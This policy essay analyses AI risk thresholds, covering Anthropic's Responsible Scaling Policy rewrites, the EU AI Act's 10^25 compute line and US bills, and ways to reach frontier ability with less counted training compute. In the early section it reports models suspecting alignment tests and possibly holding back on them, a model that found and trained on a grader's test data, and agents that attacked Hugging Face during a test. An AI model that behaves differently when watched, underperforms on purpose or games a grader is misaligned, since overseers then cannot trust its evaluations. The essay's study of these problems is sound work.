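All of these readings rely on a model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96 percent of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed as a limitation that such awareness might be more common than the company believed.

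A model that considers whether it is being tested may not act on that suspicion, and the institute's figure comes from tests of behavior, not ability. A model can't fake a skill it lacks, so a high score on an ability test shows the ability, provided the model didn't cheat. (Mythos Preview did cheat on two of Anthropic's research tasks. In one, it found the grader's test data and trained on it, and the company threw out those runs.) A low score could come from a model that lacks the skill or from one that held back. Suspicion of a test therefore mostly weakens the evidence that a model lacks an ability, which is the evidence that keeps it under the lighter rules.

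Suppose a model is equally likely to be above or below a threshold. A model below it fails a certain test 95 percent of the time, and a model above it fails 10 percent of the time. After a failure, the chance that the model is above the threshold drops from 50 percent to about 10 percent. Now suppose that models above the threshold sometimes hold back, so they fail 40 percent of the time. After a failure, the chance that the model is above the threshold is then about 30 percent.

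Tests of good behavior can also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Testers can make tests more realistic, or they can try to suppress the internal signals that go with suspicion and test again, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. They can't be sure that they have removed all of the model's suspicion.

### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced the policy on February 24, 2026, less than three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6. The company must still say whether a model has crossed each threshold, but the thresholds are no longer called safety levels, and "ASL" now refers only to sets of existing safeguards. The new policy shifts the emphasis to regular Risk Reports, which estimate the overall risk from all of the company's models, and to a public roadmap of safety goals.

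Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry, then covers the company's own roadmap and reports, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In April, after questions from readers, the company added that it remained free to pause development even when the policy didn't require it. The addition creates no commitment, since any company is free to pause its own development.

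Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The old approach had also become harder to apply. Two weeks earlier, the company had written that ruling out the AI research threshold required assessments that were more subjective than it would like. A policy that depends on clear crossings isn't much use when it is usually unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold.

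The old structure also had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, although Opus 4.6 had saturated the company's cyber tests. When Mythos Preview proved able to find and exploit unknown software flaws largely by itself, Anthropic restricted it to selected partners, though no threshold required this. An overall risk assessment can cover such a danger before anyone has defined a threshold for it.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomes the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account. GovAI worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. Mowshowitz thinks that most of Anthropic's decisions are good, but that in practice the company gathers data and then decides by intuition. He wants to know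 what result on the biological tests would have counted as crossing the line.

What happened to the threshold for novel weapons shows why his question is the important one. Under the policy in April, a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped capable groups make weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic admitted that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this, because they made such groups more productive in general. It said the threshold was meant to mark a much bigger change, like constant access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably revise the wording, which it did on May 26.

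The next month, in the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that this more capable model had not crossed the threshold either, but said that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which sounds a lot like the old wording. The company announced the problem before it changed the text and had a reasonable argument that the text was too broad, so this doesn't look like threshold gaming as such. But a threshold does not constrain a company very much if the company can reword it after a model has arguably met it. By July 8 the policy had reached version 3.4, its fifth version of the year.

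### An earlier warning line

Another way to deal with uncertain measurements is to set a second, lower threshold. Google DeepMind does this in its safety framework, where an alert threshold is meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level of ability.

Anthropic's first policy had a similar margin, a "6x scaling buffer" between its tests and dangerous capabilities. In October 2024 the company admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough estimates.

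To see how wide a buffer should be, suppose the critical level is 100 on an ability scale, and a test measures ability with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 10 points. One model's true ability is 100, and another's is 80, safely below.

| Alert goes off at | Width of buffer | Chance of missing the model at 100 | Chance of a false alarm for the model at 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
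| 100 | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 90 | 10 | 16% | 16% |
| 80 | 20 | 2% | 50% |
| 70 | 30 | 0.1% | 84% |

With no buffer, the test misses a model at the critical level half the time. A 20-point buffer nearly eliminates that error, but half of the models safely below that level then trigger the alert too.

The best buffer width depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how common each type of model is. Suppose that, of 100 models, 10 are at the critical level and 90 are at 80. Widening the buffer from 10 points to 20 prevents about 1.4 misses and adds about 31 false alarms, so the wider buffer is better if a miss does more than about 23 times as much harm as a false alarm. If an alert only means more testing, a catastrophic risk easily meets that condition. If it means halting a model, the developer will want a narrow buffer or will look for reasons to doubt the alert.

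A more precise test makes both missed crossings and false alarms less likely. If the measurement error had a standard deviation of 5 points, a 10-point buffer would give a 2 percent chance of each. But the buffer also has to cover progress between tests. If models gain 10 points between rounds, a model at 90 today will reach 100 by the next round, so a 10-point buffer leaves no room for measurement error. If models underperform when they suspect they are being tested, their scores are too low by an unknown amount, and the buffer has to be even wider.

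An alert threshold also has borderline cases, but a mistake there matters less because the model is still some way from the danger. Anthropic meant its AI research threshold to work this way, triggering early in any feedback loop. Yet by August the argument was about whether a speedup had reached 2. If the company had also set an alert at 1.5, its central estimate would have passed it, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 would have mattered much less.

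## The European Union's 10^25 training-compute line

The EU avoids part of the problem that troubled Anthropic because its regulators look first at how much computation went into training a model and only then at what the model can do. The AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations as probably carrying "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

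### How Article 51 works

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Training compute above the 10^25 line only creates a presumption that a model meets this test. The provider (the company that puts the model on the market) then has to show that its model doesn't belong in the category. If a model is below the line, the European Commission has to show that it does belong.

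Article 52 sets out the procedure:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a run will cross it.
2. The provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. If it rejects it, the model keeps its systemic-risk status.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider criteria in an annex to the Act, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU, so a popular model trained with little compute could qualify.

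The Commission could use this power to catch dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold, but there is no public report of it doing so, and for now nearly all classification depends on the threshold. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year and moved the systemic-risk criteria to a "de-prioritised" list.

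### Duties and fines above the threshold

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above the threshold, Article 55 adds four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
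- track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

These duties are broad, and companies have little official detail on how to meet them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission has not yet asked for technical standards for general-purpose models. The Commission points providers to a voluntary code of practice instead, but only official standards would give companies that follow them a legal presumption of compliance.

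The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to any company with turnover below €500 million, so a startup with €20 million in turnover could in theory be fined three quarters of that amount, although fines have to be proportionate.

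The duty to report incidents has its own threshold, the definition of a "serious incident". According to Herbosch, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software package host, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. He thinks uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason. A model can therefore be trained with far more than 10^25 operations and still cause incidents that fall below the reporting threshold.

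### How many models are above it

When EU negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023, only a few models exceeded it. One was OpenAI's GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10^25. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25. It also reports that by April 2025, data from the research group Epoch AI showed about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 and two above 10^26.

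Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For a 10^26 threshold they forecast 45 to 148, with a median of 81. They got there in three steps:

1. They projected the world's total AI computing, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
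2. They assumed that 40 percent of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 percent went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

The third step explains why the count rises so fast. In their data, the computing spent on all models up to a given size is roughly proportional to that size. This implies an approximate formula for the number of new models above a threshold T in one year:

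N = (1/s) × ln(M/T)

M is the compute of the year's largest run, and s is that run's share of all training compute. Suppose s is 15 percent and M grows fourfold a year.

| Largest run | New models above 10^25 that year | New models above a tenth of the largest run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 × 10^25 | 11 | 15 |
| 2 × 10^26 | 20 | 15 |
| 8 × 10^26 | 29 | 15 |
| 3.2 × 10^27 | 38 | 15 |

With a fixed threshold T, each year adds about nine more models than the year before. If T is instead set at a tenth of the largest run M, the yearly number stays constant because M/T is always 10. Kumar and Manning's full simulation gives nearly the same result, a median of 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. The range is 6 to 35, mainly because nobody knows how concentrated the industry will be.

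The forecast doesn't directly give the number of regulated models. It includes models that companies release only outside the EU, and image and video generators that may not count as general-purpose. The rules might also discourage companies from releasing models above the threshold. But the forecast leaves out companies that modify someone else's model and may take on the duties that come with it, and Epoch AI's database covers only notable models.

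*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. No model on the market had crossed 10^26 when President Biden's executive order adopted that threshold in 2023.

### The dispute over updating the number

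Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might make this necessary. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local firms. He also reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported revising it and adding a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief national governments that September. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the member states can block. It preferred to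 keep the question separate from wider efforts to simplify EU digital law.

Nine months later the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months and saw a conflict between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, but at the end of August the Center for Data Innovation still gave the threshold as 10^25.

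Changing the threshold would make it harder for companies to plan, which is a fair concern. If a company builds a compliance team for a run of 3 × 10^25 operations and the threshold moves to 10^26 the next spring, it has wasted money that a rival saved by waiting. But not knowing whether the threshold will change also makes planning hard, and that uncertainty has now lasted more than a year.

The Act lets a provider contest the presumption only "exceptionally", which suited a market with a few models above the threshold. If there are 165 such models, most will be well behind the leaders, and their providers will have a good argument that these models don't match the most advanced ones. The Commission would have to decide each case separately unless it adopted a standard procedure, such as a set of benchmarks on which a provider could show that its model was behind.

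A standard route would also expose a weakness in the legal definition, because a model that trails the leaders can still be dangerous. Suppose a model in 2026 can help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack, and the Commission treats it as a systemic risk. If the leaders are much better by 2028, the provider of a new model with the same ability could rebut the presumption by showing that it doesn't match the best models. The attack would be just as damaging, unless defenses had improved.

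### The same number in Washington

In October 2026, critics in a US dispute also called the 10^25 figure too low. The main federal bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and lets the Commerce Department adjust that number by rule (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and the very largest to also hire licensed outside verifiers.

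The lower figure comes from a draft bill by Anthropic that Politico published on October 16. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked it the next day. He wrote in a post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the point on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Sacks argues that the rule would strengthen the large companies it was meant to restrain, because they can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small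 ones.

The figure of 100 is right, but compute was only half of what Anthropic proposed. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) recommended covering a developer only if it meets both of these conditions:

- it develops models that require more than 10^25 operations to train
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development

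Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, described the draft bill as translating the framework's ideas into legislative language (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If the draft keeps the money conditions, a startup with $50 million to spend and a model trained with 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations would have no duties under it.

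Sacks's word "eventually" applies more strongly to established companies. Heim and Koessler put the computing for a run of 10^25 operations at about $7 million in 2024. If prices have halved since then, it now costs about $3.5 million, which many software companies could afford. As the compute condition becomes easy to meet, the financial conditions decide almost entirely which companies the rule covers, so the definition of AI revenue matters a lot. If a company that adds AI features to its accounting software has to count all of its sales, the rule could reach firms that are not usually considered frontier developers.

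Anthropic says the number reflects its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models", and that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later because those requirements may fall. Sacks wants a compute threshold to identify the leading companies, while Anthropic wants it to identify models that could be dangerous. A model a hundred times smaller than the leaders' can meet Anthropic's criterion but not Sacks's. The evidence for either choice of number is thin. The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for any of the figures now in use, and Anthropic's framework doesn't show that danger begins at 10^25.

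Sacks thought the draft's compute threshold was too low, and safety advocates thought its harm threshold was too high. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if Commerce persuaded a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the casualty and damage figures in California's SB 53. Cimino defended the figures as existing law but said it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Mowshowitz thinks the old figures were always a compromise and that the attack on Hugging Face has strengthened the case for lower ones.

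The two bills also differ in how they would keep their rules up to date. Anthropic's framework recommends that a government agency review the criteria for covered developers every year. But Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft never lets Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could strengthen the rules if they went out of date. The FRONTIER Act would override those state laws too, but officials could change its compute threshold without a new law, which makes it clearly better designed in that respect. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's language on state laws.

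### Fixed, indexed and relative thresholds

A fixed number is the easiest threshold to apply and the quickest to go out of date. It could be indexed, meaning changed every year by a set formula, but the formula would depend on the threshold's purpose. Starting from 10^25 in December 2023, a threshold that rose fourfold a year, in step with the largest training runs, would have reached 6.4 × 10^26 by December 2026. A threshold that tracked a constant capability would have halved every nine months, using the estimate of algorithmic progress cited earlier, and fallen to about 6 × 10^23 by the same date. The two results differ by a factor of about a thousand.

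Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 defence of compute thresholds, proposes that regulators test every model above the threshold and says they could raise it if they found nothing dangerous. This plan was sensible while frontier models were harmless. But in September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks, so by the plan's own logic the threshold shouldn't rise past the size at which such abilities appear. Better algorithms will then bring the same abilities to smaller models, which an unchanged threshold will miss.

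A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the largest run, keeps the regulator's workload steady without anyone having to predict growth. But it makes a company's duties depend on what its rivals do. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations would have to know the size of the largest run in the world, which companies often keep secret. If a competitor then trained a model with ten times more compute than any before it, the threshold would also rise tenfold, and several models would drop out of regulation on the same day without having become any safer. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting the threshold each January from the previous year's largest run.

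The table applies four kinds of trigger to invented cases from late 2026, assuming that the largest run used 10^27 operations.

| Case | Fixed at 10^25 | Indexed upward, now 6.4 × 10^26 | A tenth of the largest run | Company spends over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Startup with a 2 × 10^25 model, spending $50 million | Covered | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Well-funded lab with a 3 × 10^26 model, spending $2 billion | Covered | Missed | Covered | Covered |
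| Leading lab's largest model, 10^27 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The same lab's small model, 5 × 10^24 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Covered |

### Regulating the company instead of the model

The last column follows a proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research institute, to base the trigger for frontier AI regulation on characteristics of the company, such as its total annual spending on AI research or computing. The rules would focus more on the developer's procedures and activities than on each model. Carnegie would keep rules for particular models or uses but rely on them less.

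This suits some of the dangers better than a threshold for each model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI during a test, and one of the two models behind them wasn't on sale. A rule about how a company secures its test environments applies whichever model is running. Regulating companies would also reduce the regulator's workload, since 165 models might come from 20 or 30 companies. A company knows its budget in advance, so the trigger keeps much of the legal certainty of a compute threshold.

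Spending is also an imperfect measure of danger. A company could spend $1 billion a year on self-driving cars or drug discovery without training a general-purpose model, which is a good reason to keep a compute condition alongside the spending one, as Anthropic's framework does. A company could also reduce its apparent spending by moving research into a separate firm. California's revenue test addresses this by including affiliates, but a contractor or a loosely connected partner might still fall outside it.

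The more serious gap is the small developer with a dangerous model. If the compute needed for a capability halves every nine months, one that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^25 in five years, and a company with a few million dollars could build it. A spending trigger would miss that company, and so would a rising or relative compute threshold. The fixed EU threshold would barely cover it, along with hundreds of models that nobody worries about. A workable system might require outside audits and a full safety program based on company size, and keep a low compute threshold for one inexpensive duty, such as notifying the regulator and running a short set of tests for dangerous abilities.

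The Commission couldn't adopt that whole system on its own. Article 51 lets it amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators, which is probably enough to raise or lower the 10^25 threshold and to make rebuttal easier. Making company size the trigger would require the Parliament and the member states to change the law again. In the meantime, the Commission's power to designate individual models is the only part of the Act that can cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

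## Reaching frontier ability with less counted training compute

Compute thresholds work only if highly capable models require a lot of counted training compute. Developers can reduce that compute in several ways, some of which can leave a highly capable model well under the threshold.

For an ordinary language model the count is simple. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the approximation

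C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training run. A model with 250 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the EU's threshold. The formula leaves out how much a model gains from each operation, what it inherits from earlier models, and how much computing it uses to answer a question. A developer can improve any of these while C stays the same.

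According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains in ability since January 2025 have come increasingly from techniques applied after the main training run and from extra computing when the model is used.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways to reach a given ability with less counted training compute: fine-tuning, reusing earlier models, expanding a small model into a larger one, and spending more compute when people use the model. The paper checks each against Executive Order 14110, the EU's AI Act and California's vetoed SB 1047. Since then, California has passed SB 53 and the European Commission has published its guidelines, which settle several questions the paper left open.

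### What an EU developer has to count

The guidelines' general rule is that a provider counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. They give these examples:

| Counts toward 10^25 | Doesn't count |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-training, and the provider's own later fine-tuning | Safety tests that don't improve the model |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the provider throws away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can download |
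| Training earlier weights that the provider merges into the model or starts from | Training a "parent" model whose outputs the model learned from |
| | Training helper models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Experiments that taught the staff something but didn't feed into the model |

The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pre-training as development of the same model, so a company can't restart the count of training compute by giving an update a new name.

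Compute estimates only have to be accurate to within 30 percent. A provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 operations may have used anything from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, so a model slightly above the threshold can be reported as below it.

### Fine-tuning

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then trains it further on general data with another 3 × 10^25 and calls the second stage fine-tuning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110, but the order didn't specify whether the second stage counted. SB 1047 would have counted it only if the model had already been over the threshold. SB 53 and the AI Act both count it, so a developer working on its own model can largely no longer avoid their thresholds this way.

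Pistillo and Villalobos wanted a narrower rule for the United States that would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. The rule was meant to separate retraining that is labeled as fine-tuning from everyday fine-tuning, most of which uses far less compute. Everyday fine-tuning is also common. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

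They got the 15 percent from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. The error varies by about 1 percent by chance, so they looked for an improvement of 2 percent, enough to be confident that it was real. That takes

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, or 14.4 percent more, which they rounded up. The rule adds up separate rounds, so four rounds of 5 percent each would count.

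This rule relies on average prediction error, which measures broad ability, but a narrow skill can improve with much less training. The paper cites work in which 0.1 to 1 percent extra training drastically improved results on some tasks. If the concern is one dangerous skill, such as help with a weapon, a 15 percent threshold is far too high.

### The one-third rule for other companies

Counting training compute gets harder when one company modifies another's model. In the Commission's view, the modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat compute as the sign of this, so the modifier becomes responsible if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

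If training the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 10^25. By the formula above, reaching that limit means training on about 6.7 trillion more tokens, a third of the original 20 trillion. If the modifier can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

| Modifier's compute | Knows or can estimate the original's 3 × 10^25 | Can't know or estimate it |
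| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × 10^24 | Not responsible | Not responsible |
| 5 × 10^24 | Not responsible | Responsible |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | Responsible | Responsible |

In the middle row, the same work carries different duties depending on what the original developer discloses. The work uses about 17 percent as much compute as the original, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate is enough to improve general abilities measurably. A modifier that becomes responsible for a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties attached to that status.

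The European Commission has good reason to use a fraction, because adding the same amount of data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, and a fixed number would burden people who modify large models. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below the limit, and that the guidelines aren't legally binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

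However, the one-third test leaves a gap just under the systemic-risk threshold. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another modifies it with 2.4 × 10^24 more, the total is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, but the modifier has used only 30 percent of the original compute. On the one-third test alone, neither company has systemic-risk duties. The same can happen with any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 operations and the threshold. Merging two companies' models could have a similar result, because it combines their training while using very little new compute. The Commission could still decide that the change was significant, or designate the model as having systemic risk.

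Compute is also a poor guide to changes that make a model less safe. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to treat jailbreaking, which gets a model to ignore its restrictions, as a substantial modification. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers a test based on how much better the modified model performs, which is likely to track some risks well but can only be applied after the modification is finished. Another option is to exempt modifiers when the original developer can monitor and control what they do. That would encourage companies to choose models with such controls, but it could unfairly penalize open-source models.

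### Reusing and expanding earlier models

A developer can use an older model to speed up the training of a new one. In *kickstarting*, a trained AI agent demonstrates a task to a new agent, which learns from it but can surpass it. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the new agent matched the results of ordinary training in about a tenth of the steps and finished with 42 percent better performance. In *reincarnation*, a developer reuses earlier reinforcement learning work. The reported savings are 10 to 15 times for matching the old agent, but only 2 to 5 times for surpassing it.

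Under the EU guidelines, the compute used to train an older model counts toward a new model's total if the new model starts from the older one's weights, but seems not to count if the new model only learns from the older one's behavior. This is because the Commission excludes parent models from which a model learns.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two fixes. The first would cover any model whose teacher was above the threshold, however little compute the new model used. The second would lower the threshold about tenfold for models that reuse earlier ones, to 10^24 operations in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. They acknowledge that their estimates of the compute saved come from experiments that weren't designed to measure it. The first fix could also cover a tiny customer-service bot that learned from a frontier model.

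In model expansion, the developer trains a small network, adds untrained parts, and continues training the larger network. Part of it is already trained, so it learns faster than a network of the same size trained from scratch.

Studies have found savings of 20 to 76 percent. With a 20 percent saving, a run that would normally take 1.2 × 10^25 operations needs 9.6 × 10^24 and falls below the EU threshold. With a 76 percent saving, a run that would normally take 4 × 10^25 also falls below it. The 76 percent figure comes from an image model. The same method saved 39 and 60 percent on two language models, and all three models were small by current standards.

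EU developers have to count the compute used for both the small network's training and its later growth. The total can still be below the threshold because the method uses less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the EU, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious.

This fix treats one efficient technique more strictly than others. A better optimizer or cleaner data can reduce training compute just as much, and regulators can't adjust the threshold separately for every improvement in machine learning. They would also have to find out which techniques a developer used, and developers often keep those secret. Periodically lowering the threshold for everyone would be simpler.

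### Distillation

Distillation means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". These outputs can be richer training data than ordinary text. Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation with kickstarting and reincarnation, and it is the easiest of the three to apply to language models.

Six people developed Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and took about a tenth of ChatGPT's training compute. In another experiment, the best student models matched ordinary models with 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving, so a tenfold saving is near the optimistic end. Even a student with a tenth as many parameters saves only about 3.3-fold if the developer trains it on three times as many tokens.

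The EU's rules allow a large difference between teacher and student:

- The teacher has 1 trillion parameters and learns from 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations. None of this counts for the student.
- The teacher writes 1 trillion tokens of private training text. This takes about 2 × 10^24 operations and does count.
- The student has 100 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens in all, including the teacher's. This takes 6 × 10^24 operations and counts.

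The student's total is 8 × 10^24, below the threshold, although its teacher is twelve times over it. Counting discarded samples can put the student over the threshold. If the teacher writes 4 trillion tokens and the developer keeps only the best quarter, generating all the text takes 8 × 10^24 and the student's total rises to 1.4 × 10^25.

Excluding the teacher's training compute makes sense when the teacher belongs to another company, because the student's developer may be unable to learn the figure, but it makes less sense when one company owns both. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher, which a company trains above the threshold, never releases, and uses only to make a smaller model for sale. In California, training the teacher would make the company a frontier developer even if it never released the model, though the student might not be a frontier model. In the EU,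 a company can place a model on the market by using it for internal processes that are essential to a product. Whether writing training data for another model counts as such a process is debatable.

A reasonable compromise would be to cover a student model whenever its developer also trained a teacher above the threshold. The developer would already know the teacher's training compute, and the rule wouldn't cover the Orca team, which didn't train its teacher.

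### Spending more compute at use

Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5 percent of attempts. If a user makes 100 independent attempts and can recognize a correct answer, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99 percent. The user can then reliably solve a problem that the same model usually fails in a single attempt.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than normal to answer a question can match the effect of roughly 100 times more training. In mathematics and coding, where users can often check answers, 100,000 to a million times more can match the effect of 1,000 to 10,000 times more training. The normal amount depends on the model's size. Developers usually increase training data in proportion to size, so training compute grows with the square of the size, while the compute for each token of an answer grows in proportion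 to the size. A model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses about 10^11 operations per token.

Regulators would add the equivalent amount to the training total. If a developer ran the 10^24 model at 10^14 operations instead of 10^11, they would treat it as a model trained with about 10^26.

A developer's training total is mostly settled by the time of release, but every user can choose a different amount of inference. The same model could be below the threshold for a casual user and above it for a user who runs it a thousand times. When the weights are public, the developer doesn't know how much inference users run. Cost limits the problem somewhat, because a product that costs a thousand times more per answer is hard to sell, but a criminal group that needs only one working answer doesn't have that difficulty.

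No law has adopted anything like the proposed adjustment. *Beyond Training*, from September 2026, based its finding that no compute threshold covers inference on the EU's AI Act, the revoked US order and a non-binding UK code. SB 53, which it doesn't include, also counts only training. Once a model is covered in the EU, its provider has to assess its risks for as long as it is in use. But this leaves out models that are never covered, even though extra inference makes them more capable than their training compute suggests.

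*Beyond Training* reviews twenty ways of governing inference directly, and rates fifteen as using technology that companies already sell. Those ratings assume a cooperative company and users of low or medium skill. None of the twenty would be adequate against a government determined to evade them. Cloud companies could verify the identity of customers who buy large amounts of inference, as some researchers propose for training, but this is harder for inference because the requests are small and numerous, and inspecting them intrudes on privacy.

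Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. But he notes that if a dangerous result needs a lot of inference, the user may still need a large cluster, which regulators could monitor.

### Training spread over many sites

Distributed training divides a training run among many locations. The total number of operations doesn't fall and still counts toward the threshold, but outsiders are less likely to notice the run.

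Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer that keeps every site below the strictest registration limit proposed for computing clusters. The simulated run, combined across sites, exceeded the thresholds in both the EU and California. This is another example of accumulation, since each site is too small to register and nobody adds them up.

How much distributed training weakens oversight depends on its cost and the quality of the resulting models. Hardware for a distributed run of 10^25 operations would cost about three times as much as for a run in a single place, and hardware for a distributed run of 10^26 would cost more than a hundred times as much as for one of 10^25. Rahman says that this is currently unattractive, though a developer might pay if regulation became much stricter. He estimates that a distributed run of 10^26 operations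 would produce a model only about as good as an ordinary run of 2 × 10^25. He concludes that distributed training could match current frontier models, but his figures don't support that for the leading models of late 2026, which probably use far more compute.

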